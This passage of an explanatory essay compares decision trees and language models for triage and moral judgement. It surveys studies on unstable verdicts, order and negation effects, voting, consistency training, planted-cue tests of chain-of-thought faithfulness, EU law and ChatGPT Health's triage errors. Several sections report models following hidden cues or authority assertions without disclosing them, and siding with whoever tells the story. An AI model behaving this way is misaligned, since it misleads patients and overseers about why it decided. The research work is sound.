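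The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. These changed 19.4% of their verdicts, which is only slightly better. Verdicts tended to be less stable on disputes where the reasoning text showed a model rechecking its conclusion. But the models did most of their checking on the same disputes, which were probably the hardest, so this doesn't mean that checking makes verdicts less stable.

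### When a changed answer is justified

Before counting changed answers as faults, a researcher has to decide which additions to a case are relevant, and that decision is partly a moral judgement.

In their third group of rewrites, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added one sentence to each dispute, and about 11% of verdicts changed. It is hard to say which of these sentences should change a verdict. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is new evidence about the narrator's behaviour, and it might well change a thoughtful friend's mind. "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" is weaker evidence, because nobody knows what those people heard.

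A third addition supplied hardly any evidence. A man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine had often made her severely anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. When he wrote "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was in the wrong, three of the four blamed him. He had treated his girlfriend the same way in both versions, though his self-assurance might be evidence about his character.

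Cai and colleagues describe a similar case in triage. When relatives or friends played down the symptoms in a test of ChatGPT Health, its advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. A relative may play down symptoms because they know the patient always looks pale, or because they don't want to spend the night in a hospital.

Researchers could have several people sort possible additions to a case as relevant or irrelevant before any model sees them. Suppose a model changes its decision in 30% of cases when researchers add a fact that everyone agrees is relevant, 25% when they add one that everyone agrees is irrelevant, and 8% when they merely ask again. Most of the changes after relevant facts would then be due to instability. If irrelevant facts changed only 9% of decisions, most of the changes after relevant facts would be responses to those facts. Additions on which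 the sorters disagree would need a separate category, because neither changing the decision nor keeping it would count as an error.

### "He should" and "he should not"

Negation is a cleaner test because it adds no facts. In one scenario, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. A model that disagrees with "He should rob the store" should generally agree with "He should not rob the store."

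In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) put 14 dilemmas like this one to 16 models, 30 times for each wording. In the robbery dilemma, commercial models from US companies agreed 40% of the time that he should rob the store and 2% of the time that he should not. A coherent respondent's two agreement rates would add up to about 100%. Elkins and Chun count disagreement with "should not" as support for the action, so they report these results as 40% support under the positive wording and 98% under the negative one.

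That was an extreme case. Averages over all 14 dilemmas were as follows:

| Models | Support when asked "should" | Support when asked "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 24% | 77% |
| US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Chinese commercial models | 37% | 21% |

The researchers also used a more complicated pair of wordings ("save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store", and its negative). They scored each model by the difference between its highest and lowest support across all four wordings. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were the most consistent, both at 0.18. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, and two of the small open models scored 0.86. Medical dilemmas had the lowest average, 0.36, compared with 0.65 for financial ones, but each field had only two dilemmas. Even on the medical dilemmas, support among commercial models fell from 41% to 7% when "should" became "should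 not".

Some of this instability comes from the answer format rather than the models' moral views. Each model had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before giving its reasons, and the two sometimes conflicted. For example, a model might disagree with "He should not rob the store" and then explain that robbery is wrong. People read a sample of 198 complete responses and found that 39 of the 102 counted as support did not really support the action. In 25 of those 39, the reasoning opposed it. Based on these readings, Elkins and Chun estimate that genuine support across all the models was 34% under the positive wording and 26% under the negative wording, a far smaller difference than the one in the first row of the table.

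The distinction does little to help software that acts on the model's choice. A triage system that extracts only the word "disagree" from the answer will act on the wrong decision, even if the paragraph below it is sound.

Disagreeing with "should not" could also mean that the action is allowed but not required, which would be coherent. The readers found only one response of that kind.

### Priorities that form a circle

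A language model that compares patients two at a time can violate transitivity by ranking them in a circle, as the hospital rule does with Ana, Ben and Cleo. If staff compare two patients from such a circle of three and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins and gets the treatment.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for circles of this kind, using wrongs rather than patients. Each wrong was a one-sentence description of someone violating one of seven values: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers used six groups of wrongs, ranging from severe to mild, with one wrong per value in each group. The models had to pick the worse wrong in each of a group's 21 pairs, and they saw every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices per model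 and 60 in all.

They read, rather than sampled, each model's answers from the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as its next word piece, so random variation between runs could not affect the results. The models ran without reasoning because these probabilities are available only for an immediate answer.

In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the option the model favoured in every pair. In only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2, did the model favour the higher-ranked wrong with at least 90% probability in every pair. Wasson and colleagues also considered whether a model might be switching at random between several sensible rankings, but only 13 sets fitted that description.

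Sixty percent is a better result than it sounds. If a model chose by coin toss, the chance that all 21 choices would fit one ranking is

$$\frac{7!}{2^{21}} \approx 0.0024$$

or about one in 400. The test is also strict, since a single pair near 50–50 can break an otherwise orderly set. The models' choices therefore had plenty of structure.

The effect of order is more troubling. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the set of violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and group. Many of these differences may be small, because two neighbours swapping places is enough to count, but some were large. In one group, Grok 4.1 ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and as the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest model, with three of its six groups unaffected.

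### What averaging hides

Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair. This gave four of the five models a clean ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier study had also put those two at the ends. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match any of the individual sets that went into it.

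An invented example with three wrongs shows how this can happen:

| | First order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B is worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A is worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first order, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. The reversed order gives the opposite cycle. Averaging the two gives a consistent ranking, with A worst, then B, then C.

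Averaging over the two orders can be useful if a model leans towards whichever option comes first, because the average cancels that leaning and may be the best available estimate of what remains. But Wasson and colleagues' averages also mixed severe wrongs with mild ones, where a different ranking could be reasonable. An average also doesn't describe any decision the model made. A patient whose case goes through the system once gets the result for the order used.

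The test does not show whether reasoning would help. It also excluded Claude, whose developer does not provide the probabilities. In every group, people rated physical harms as more severe than disloyal acts, so the averaged ranking may partly reflect severity instead of a view about which values matter most.

### Asking several times and voting

The simplest remedy for poor repeatability is to run the model several times and take the majority. Suppose a decision between two options comes out one way in 90% of runs. Two separate runs agree if both give the usual answer or both give the unusual one:

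$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

A majority vote of five runs gives the usual answer about 99.1% of the time, so two such votes disagree less than 2% of the time, compared with 18% for two single runs.

Voting stabilises decisions much less when a model's runs are almost evenly split. If 60% of runs favour one option, two single runs agree 52% of the time, and two majority votes of five runs each agree only 57% of the time. Reaching 98% agreement would take about 130 runs per vote. This is probably undesirable, because the vote would make a slight leaning look like a firm decision.

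Voting also cannot remove a bias that every run shares. Suppose a model chooses the thief in 90% of runs when the prompt lists the thief first, and the person who tried to stop him in 90% of runs when the prompt lists that person first. With single runs, the two orders lead to different decisions 82% of the time. Taking the majority vote of five runs makes the decision for each order more repeatable, but the two orders then lead to different decisions 98% of the time.

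Setting the temperature to zero has the same limitation. Elkins and Chun found that it did not reduce the effect of negation, and the order effects in Wasson and colleagues' test appeared without any sampling. Splitting the votes equally between the two orders would help more. In the thief's case the result would be close to a tie, which would at least show that the model has no preference that holds in both orders. Weighted self-consistency, which subtracts the answers given under opposite instructions, counters a fixed bias towards one option but does not by itself vary the order.

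Kopka and colleagues tested whether majority voting made models more accurate at triaging their symptom descriptions. Taking the majority answer from ten runs lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on average. The models' errors were mostly over-triage, and most runs made the same ones. This was clearest for GPT-4.5, which was either right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten for each patient, so voting could not change its accuracy.

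Choosing the least urgent advice from the ten runs did better, raising accuracy by an average of 4 points, because it counteracted the shared bias. But the rule is dangerous, because it gives the wrong advice if even one run misses an emergency. GPT-5 without reasoning missed an emergency in 2 of 20 runs. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten runs misses an emergency is 65%. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so the gain in accuracy barely reflects this risk.

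### Training a model to be steadier

Reasoning is a more promising way to reduce some kinds of instability, but it can make others worse. Elkins and Chun found that Grok 4.1 was less sensitive to wording with reasoning than without it, scoring 0.20 rather than 0.47 on their measure. In Kopka and colleagues' study, however, reasoning made the GPT-5 models less repeatable.

Developers could instead train for consistency directly, but they would have to be careful not to reward consistency alone. A rule that sends every patient to the emergency department always gives the same answer, however the case is worded, but it would be right in only half of Cai and colleagues' cases.

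Some measures reward consistency even when decisions get worse. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) had three models choose which of two patients a doctor should see first. He measured how well each model's choices agreed with his, and how well they agreed with each other over three runs. To judge whether showing a model examples of his decisions had helped, he added the changes in these two figures. If agreement with him fell by 0.1 and agreement between runs rose by 0.3, this index would show an improvement of 0.2, although the model had moved further from his choices. Kohane allows consistency to be weighted differently, but only reporting the two figures separately removes the problem.

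A training experiment at Google DeepMind produced a similar split. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to improve a model's moral judgement by rewarding good arguments. They used Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, and 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then compared the arguments in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. If it preferred a different argument when the order changed, the comparison counted as a tie. The training made the model more likely to write arguments like the winners.

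The researchers then tested the model on material it had not trained on:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is hedged or indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the assumptions in a user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

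The model became more decisive and less sensitive to order, but its judgement did not improve on any of the last three measures. Accepting an assumption can matter a great deal in triage. If a medic asks which of the other casualties to treat first, "since this one is obviously faking", a good adviser would question the premise before ranking anyone. The fourth row also shows a serious failure of invariance, because the model supported both sides in nearly half of the disputes, depending on who was telling the story. Training halved another kind of inconsistency but barely reduced this one.

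The model itself scored how often it accepted users' assumptions, which is a weak way to measure a small change. When a larger model from the same family rescored the answers, the rate still rose, by 4.3 points. The experiment covered only one size of model, with a single training run for each version, and no person rated the arguments. But two variants of the training produced the same pattern, and so did putting four chosen examples in the prompt without any training. With those examples, the untrained model changed its verdict in only 2.1% of cases when the options swapped places, and sided with the storyteller less often, but it accepted users' assumptions in 29% of posts. A hospital that tested such a system only by swapping the order of the patients would have approved the version most likely to go along with a medic's mistake.

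## Which system gives the better explanation?

A patient who has to wait while someone else gets treatment can ask why, whether a tree or a language model made the decision. The answer should be faithful, meaning that it states what produced the decision. The patient should be able to understand it and find it believable. It should also morally justify treating the other person first.

An explanation can meet any one of these standards and fail the others. "The program ranks patients by postcode" is easy to understand, and it is faithful if that is how the program works, but it does not justify the ranking. A paragraph about the equal worth of every patient may comfort a family and contain a sound moral argument, even if equal worth played no part in the decision.

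Suppose that neither the thief nor the person who tried to stop him can walk after the car hits them. The thief is breathing 34 times a minute, and the defender's results on START's other checks are all normal, so START tags the thief red and the defender yellow. If the defender's brother asks why, a paramedic can tell him that the thief was breathing too fast. That explanation is faithful, and the brother can check it. But if he objects that the thief was committing a crime, the paramedic would need a reason from outside the tree, such as that doctors should consider only medical status, as the WMA's 2006 statement required.

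Mistral-7B cited severity when it chose the thief and "moral merit" when it chose the defender. Both explanations are easy to understand, and the second at least addresses the brother's complaint, with a reason that the thief's family could dispute. It is harder to judge whether the explanations are faithful. The choice and the stated reason changed together when the instructions changed, so the instructions probably affected the choice. But the model might also have favoured whichever person the prompt named first, and nobody could tell that from reading the explanation.

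### What a path leaves out

A tree's path is a faithful explanation by construction, but it can include facts that made no difference. For the woman from the bus crash, the path lists her breathing rate and her normal pulse, but she would still have been red with a faster breathing rate or no pulse at the wrist. A shorter explanation is that she could not walk, was breathing and could not follow a command. Someone who hears the full list might wrongly conclude that her normal pulse made her more urgent.

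A casualty who is breathing 30 times a minute and gets a yellow tag can learn from the tree's path that red begins above 30, but not why the cutoff is there. START's designers could defend it with figures on how often casualties die at each breathing rate and a judgment about how many red tags the ambulances can handle. In a learned tree, the cutoff may be 30 only because that value gave the lowest average impurity in the training data, which doesn't show that it is fair to people on either side of it.

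Rescuers need a cut-off somewhere, but that doesn't justify choosing 30 over 28. Under Daniels and Sabin's account, the hospital would have to publish a reason for the number itself. Readable weights, like METHAD's, have the same problem, because people can see how much a patient's refusal counts but not why it should count that much.

### How large a tree can people follow?

In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, one participant called a decision tree "the most logical one". Others found even a tree with two features and two layers too much like a computer program, and one said it would be hard to explain to family. Another just wanted their own position marked on the tree.

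*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a more direct test of understanding. The researchers gave 231 people an explanation of how a computer agent behaves and asked them to predict what the agent would do. People given a decision tree got an average of 1.1 to 1.3 more questions right than people given a prose description, but participants preferred the prose. People may therefore prefer a language model's written reasons to a tree's path even when they understand the path better.

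Larger trees are harder to follow. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a suggested limit of five to nine items that people can take in. START's five questions are within this range. When the researchers raised the maximum tree depth from four levels to 20, the explanations went well beyond that limit and the trees became less accurate.

The limit matters less to a patient than to an inspector. The most stable trees in Bertsimas and Digalakis's study averaged about 44 nodes. A tree of that size has around 22 outcomes, but if it is balanced, each patient reaches one after four or five questions and could easily follow that path. An inspector who wants to know whether the hospital treats some other group worse has to read the whole tree.

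Algorithms can also be designed to produce shorter paths. *Succinct Explanations With Cascading Decision Trees* (2020) presents a method that shortened the explanations of positive results by over 40%. But very short trees can explain too little. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) gives the example of a tree that classifies mushrooms by checking only whether they have an odour. The tree is easy to follow, but it explains almost nothing about what distinguishes one kind of mushroom from another.

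### Planting a cue

A language model has no decision path to read, so researchers test its explanations by experiment. They ask the model a question, then repeat it with an added cue that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the cue.

In the thief's case, the cue might be "A senior surgeon thinks the medic should treat the defender." If adding this cue changes the model's answer from the thief to the defender, but its explanation cites only moral merit, the explanation omits the surgeon's opinion, which changed the answer.

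Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their cues was a set of example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. Such cues changed the answers of GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned the cues.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), of two newer models. When a cue changed the answer, the CoT included the cue 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Explanations that left out the cue were longer on average than those that included it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more complete.

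*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using the same six kinds of cue. The models' overall rates of mentioning the cue ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. When the cue was a user's stated opinion, they mentioned it only 53.9% of the time. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

These rates depend partly on how researchers define a mention. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates that differed by up to 13 percentage points. In a simpler keyword count, Young found signs of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the cue. The final answers may also omit it because they are shorter and leave out many things. Either way, a patient who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about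 the cue.

### Misleading cues in medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. They added a hint that stated a wrong answer, such as "The correct answer is option B". The models chose the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did.

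A hint that claims to give the correct answer is close to an instruction, so tests that use such hints may exaggerate how easily ordinary notes would mislead a model. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes more natural cues, including a colleague's opinion, a patient's belief and a local practice.

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared two kinds of cue on 8,627 questions. They added one sentence to each question, either a made-up clinical finding that supported a wrong answer or a bare assertion that this answer was right. On a subset of 1,153 questions, they also checked whether the models' replies mentioned the added sentence.

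| Model | Chose wrong answer: made-up finding | Chose wrong answer: assertion | Reply omits finding | Reply omits assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The assertion misled all three models more often than the made-up finding did, and they mentioned it less often in their replies. GPT-5.4 did not mention the assertion in 87% of its replies to these questions, and 61% of those replies gave the wrong answer. About half of all its replies (0.87 × 0.61) therefore gave the wrong answer without mentioning the assertion, compared with about 1% for the made-up finding.

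GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 71 percentage points more often when an assertion was attributed to an authority, but only 4 points more often when it was attributed to a patient. It can be sensible to trust a consultant more than a patient about a diagnosis. But if a reply is based on the consultant's opinion, the nurse reading it needs to know that, or she may mistake it for an independent second opinion.

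The models' reasoning texts were far more informative than their replies, and left out the cue in only 2% to 19% of cases. Linzmayer and Elhadad had another language model check for decisions that a cue had corrupted. Given guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them when it read one open model's reasoning, but at most 32% when it read any model's replies. It wrongly flagged 5% of sound decisions in each case. If 100 of 1,000 triage decisions were corrupted, the checker would catch 78 from the reasoning or at most 32 from the replies, with 45 false alarms either way. Hospitals often cannot check the full reasoning, because the companies that sell the leading models withhold it.

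### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that planted-cue tests of language models confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A doctor who explains a diagnosis also does not list everything that influenced her, but leaving something out does not make the rest of her explanation false.

They found some support for this in experiments with three small models. The planted-cue test classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. The researchers then replaced the reasoning text in these failed explanations with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the text had contributed to those answers even though it did not mention the cue. Another test, which made a model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning, classed more than half of the failed explanations as faithful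 for some models.

They also sampled many explanations for each question to see whether the cue would eventually appear. If $n$ samples gave the cued answer and $c$ of them mentioned the cue, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen samples mentions it is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If two of ten samples mention the cue, the chance that three samples chosen at random include at least one of them is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 samples, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra samples hardly helped when the cue was hidden in the formatting.

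This is some evidence that the models could have mentioned the professor, but a patient normally gets one explanation. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 did so would also be about 89%, but a patient who read only one would probably not learn that the professor's opinion had decided their case.

Linzmayer and Elhadad found that an unmentioned cue can influence the answer through the reasoning text. They took 40 texts in which R1-14B had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the cue, cut each one off at various points, and had the model continue from there with the cue removed from the question. The model typically had an even chance of giving the wrong answer once it had been given about a third of the text with made-up findings, or about 72% with assertions. Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that the text affected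 the answer. But a reader who took its medical arguments to be the whole reason for the answer would still be misled.

Another way to test a model's explanation is to remove the facts it cites. Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the parts of the question it relied on, then hid the quotations one at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. They also report that wrong answers became right at a higher rate than right answers became wrong, which they interpret as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. But the two rates come from groups of very different sizes, since ChatGPT had 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Its overall accuracy fell slightly when facts were missing.

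If a model gives the same answer after researchers remove a cited fact, that is also weak evidence that the fact played no part. A good doctor who learns that a man has crushing chest pain, pain down his left arm and an abnormal heart tracing would suspect a heart attack even if one of these facts were missing, yet all three are part of her reason. Researchers would have to remove several facts together to tell whether the model relied on them.

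### Duties before the answer, consequences after it

Moral explanations have received less of this testing. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* reports how models' stated reasons changed depending on whether the models reasoned before or after choosing. The researchers wrote 640 trolley problems, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups of people. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds, eight about consequences, such as saving the most lives, and eight about duties, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable.

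The researchers subtracted the share of duty reasons from the share of consequence reasons. A gap of +1 means only consequences, −1 means only duties, and 0 means an even split. They also scored how often models saved the larger group, from 0 for never to 1 for always.

| | Reasoning before the choice | Explanation after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, all dilemmas | +0.05 | +0.23 |
| Gap, young or old people | +0.36 | +0.58 |
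| Gap, men or women | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Saving the larger group | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Reasoning before the choice was split almost evenly between duties and consequences, with an average gap of +0.05 towards duties. According to the paper's abstract, this reasoning tends to favour duties, but that is mostly in comparison with the explanations given after the choice, about 61% of which appealed to consequences.

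This difference does not show that the later explanations were unfaithful, because the choices changed too. A model that saves one doctor instead of five criminals can hardly justify that choice with "save the most lives", and may cite the doctor's future work, which also counts as a consequence. The researchers suggest that models choosing immediately rely on associations learned in training and then construct a justification. Such justifications would be unfaithful, but the averages would look the same if the models had made different choices for different reasons and reported those reasons accurately.

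The sorting also makes the contrast less clear. The belief that all lives have equal value counts as a duty reason, yet models that cited it more often before choosing also saved the larger group more often. Someone who says "each life counts equally, so save the five" gives both kinds of reason.

Across models, the reasons written before a choice were more closely related to how often the models saved the larger group than the reasons written afterwards were. This suggests that reasoning written before the choice better reflects how a model decides, though the researchers acknowledge that the relationship does not prove cause and effect. A stronger test would change the fact given as the reason for a choice. If the reason given for saving five people is that they outnumbered the other group, the model should be less likely to choose them when both groups have five.

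### Explanations that people like

*Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) graded ethical explanations on five qualities: rigour of analysis, breadth of considerations, depth, consistency and decisiveness. Seven models answered six newly written dilemmas, including one about dangerous surgery on a desperately ill child. GPT-4o scored all the answers out of 100. It gave itself the highest average (88.8), Claude 3.5 the second highest (88.0) and DeepSeek R1 the lowest (73.0).

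In a comparison of OpenAI's models, longer answers scored higher. GPT-4 wrote 529 words and scored 65.5, o1 wrote 1,512 and scored 89, and a Deep Research version of o1 wrote 9,765 and scored 98. Neuman and colleagues warn that a model may get a low score for being brief rather than for reasoning badly, although the ranking of the seven models hardly changed when they controlled for word count. Even with a high score, a 9,765-word explanation would be too long to help a patient's family.

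None of the five qualities is faithfulness, so an explanation could score 100 on all of them without describing how the model made its choice. The same study illustrates this. The researchers asked the models how much of their ethical reasoning came from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The average estimates for the six dilemmas ranged from 55% to 73%, although the researchers point out that the models have no means of calculating such a figure.

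People can also find a model's moral advice more convincing than an expert's. *Large Language Models as Moral Experts?* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o's advice with a *New York Times* ethics column, and people rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The model's advice may well have been better, but the ratings measure whether people accept an explanation and find its reasons good, not whether those reasons produced the advice.

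Lay people's approval is a poor guide even to medical quality. Afolabi and colleagues had five doctors and ten lay people rate the three models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The doctors found clear differences between the models, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. For ChatGPT, the answers doctors considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. The groups were small, but the results agree with the comparison of trees and prose, in which people's preferences did not match their understanding.

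### An AI that reasons as its user would

In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that many people want an AI to reach its decisions by reasoning like their own. They surveyed 150 people in the United States, excluding eight who finished unusually quickly or slowly, about three kinds of imaginary system that were equally accurate. The first could not explain how it decided. The second explained this accurately but reasoned in a way that could feel foreign. The third also explained itself accurately, and reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person".

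About 87% of the participants could imagine situations in which they would prefer the human-like system. A clear majority preferred it for five of the 16 particular uses they were asked about, including decisions about scarce medical treatment and advice on moral dilemmas. Participants were least likely to have a preference when the task was predicting the weather or scheduling meetings.

Participants also ranked six systems for allocating kidneys. For most, the first choice was a human-like system that was easy to understand and modify, and the second was the same system without the ability to modify it. A system that was easy to understand and modify but used foreign reasoning came third. Participants therefore seemed to value familiar reasoning more than the ability to modify the system. But the survey described the human-like option in flattering terms, and it included no human-like system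 that was hard to understand.

Similarity looks less important in another part of the survey, where people rated how much various qualities would increase their trust in high-stakes and low-stakes decisions. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated a clear explanation 0.80 points higher for high-stakes decisions than for low-stakes ones, and correcting systematic errors 0.76 points higher. They rated deciding as the user would only 0.37 points higher.

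Real systems only partly match the options participants were given. A language model's explanation often sounds like a thoughtful person's, but participants were choosing a system whose explanations were known to be accurate. A points score would meet that condition, though some people would find it strange to add up points for a patient's children. The two-step model that Cousins and colleagues fitted to kidney choices comes closer to the preferred system, because people can read its rules and change them.

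### What European law requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses. The developers of such a system must make it transparent enough for hospitals to interpret its output, and must design it so that people can oversee it. Kidney allocation may come under another entry on the list, which covers public authorities' decisions about access to healthcare. The Act does not apply to systems used only by the military.

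Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law has delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so patients may be unable to rely on it before December 2027.

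A learned decision tree could meet Article 86 fairly easily. The hospital could give the patient their path through the tree, the answer that decided the outcome and the published reason for the cut-off. A hand-written tree like START may not come under the Act, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

If the hospital used a language model, it could describe the system's role, but presenting the model's own rationale as the main elements of the decision would be risky. Article 86 does not explicitly require a faithful explanation, though an invented one could hardly be meaningful. A doctor who read the model's advice and then decided for her own reasons could give those reasons, provided that she had really weighed the case herself. A hybrid could supply the rule that determined the final choice, but an explanation limited to that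 rule would omit how the language model had interpreted the case.

EU data protection law already sets a stricter standard for decisions made entirely by computer. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It said that explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not.

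A tree can give such an explanation directly: "You would have been red if you had been breathing more than 30 times a minute." A hospital could also rerun a language model with a different breathing rate and report the result. But it would have to run both versions several times and vary the wording, because the decision might have changed even with the same breathing rate.

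## Can the value judgement be taken out of the model and written down?

A hospital could explain a language model's triage advice more easily if it knew how the model weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary hospital visit, but usually nobody has written this down. A 2026 dispute over the product ChatGPT Health led researchers to try to measure that weighing separately from the model's medical assessment, and then to set it themselves.

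OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give health guidance to the public, including advice on how soon to see a doctor. Within weeks, OpenAI reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

### What the 52% measures

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios and made two versions of each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They presented each of the 60 vignettes in 16 ways, varying the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to care, and whether a relative or friend had played down the symptoms. This gave 960 responses.

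Each prompt asked for a short explanation and one letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now. Three doctors set the correct level for each vignette using clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes, the "edge cases", they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

ChatGPT Health did worst at the two ends of the urgency scale. It gave the right advice to 35% of the patients who could stay at home and to 48% of those who needed emergency care. It under-triaged the other 52% of emergencies, advising those patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

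The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, and Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement shows that all 64 came from two scenarios. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In a later test, it gave the correct triage level in all 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Combining the two tests would lower the under-triage rate to 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the product misses real emergencies, because both depend on which scenarios the researchers chose.

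The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In some replies, ChatGPT Health identified the slightly raised carbon dioxide in the patient's blood as an early warning sign, but advised waiting because the patient could speak in full sentences. It may have underestimated the danger, or recognised the danger but required too much certainty before recommending emergency care. We can't tell which from the wrong triage letter alone.

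Reassurance from a relative or friend had a clear effect only in edge cases. The advice differed from the tool's baseline answer in 8 of 240 responses without the reassurance and 32 of 240 with it. The raw odds ratio is about 4.5, and the reported 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) comes from a model that accounts for differences between vignettes. Ramaswamy and colleagues say in their abstract that most of the shifts were towards less urgent care, but their published replies to reviewers show that the majority was only 21 of 40. Only 3 of the 480 edge-case responses were less urgent than the doctors would accept. The reassurance therefore mostly affected which of two acceptable answers the patient received, a choice a hospital might prefer to make by policy.

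### Was the answer format to blame?

According to Pulse Today, OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. One of the journal's reviewers had already questioned the requirement to choose a letter, and Ramaswamy and colleagues listed it as a limitation.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested this objection on five other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. They wrote 17 scenarios, including asthma and ketoacidosis. They used the exam-style instructions, which required a letter as the answer and discouraged clarifying questions, in 1,275 trials. In another 850, they sent messages like those a patient might type and let the models answer freely. On matched cases, accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style instructions and 70.1% without them.

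A narrower experiment on the asthma case changed only whether the model had to choose a letter. The table shows how many of 25 responses recommended emergency care.

| Model | Letter required | Free text |
|---|---|---|
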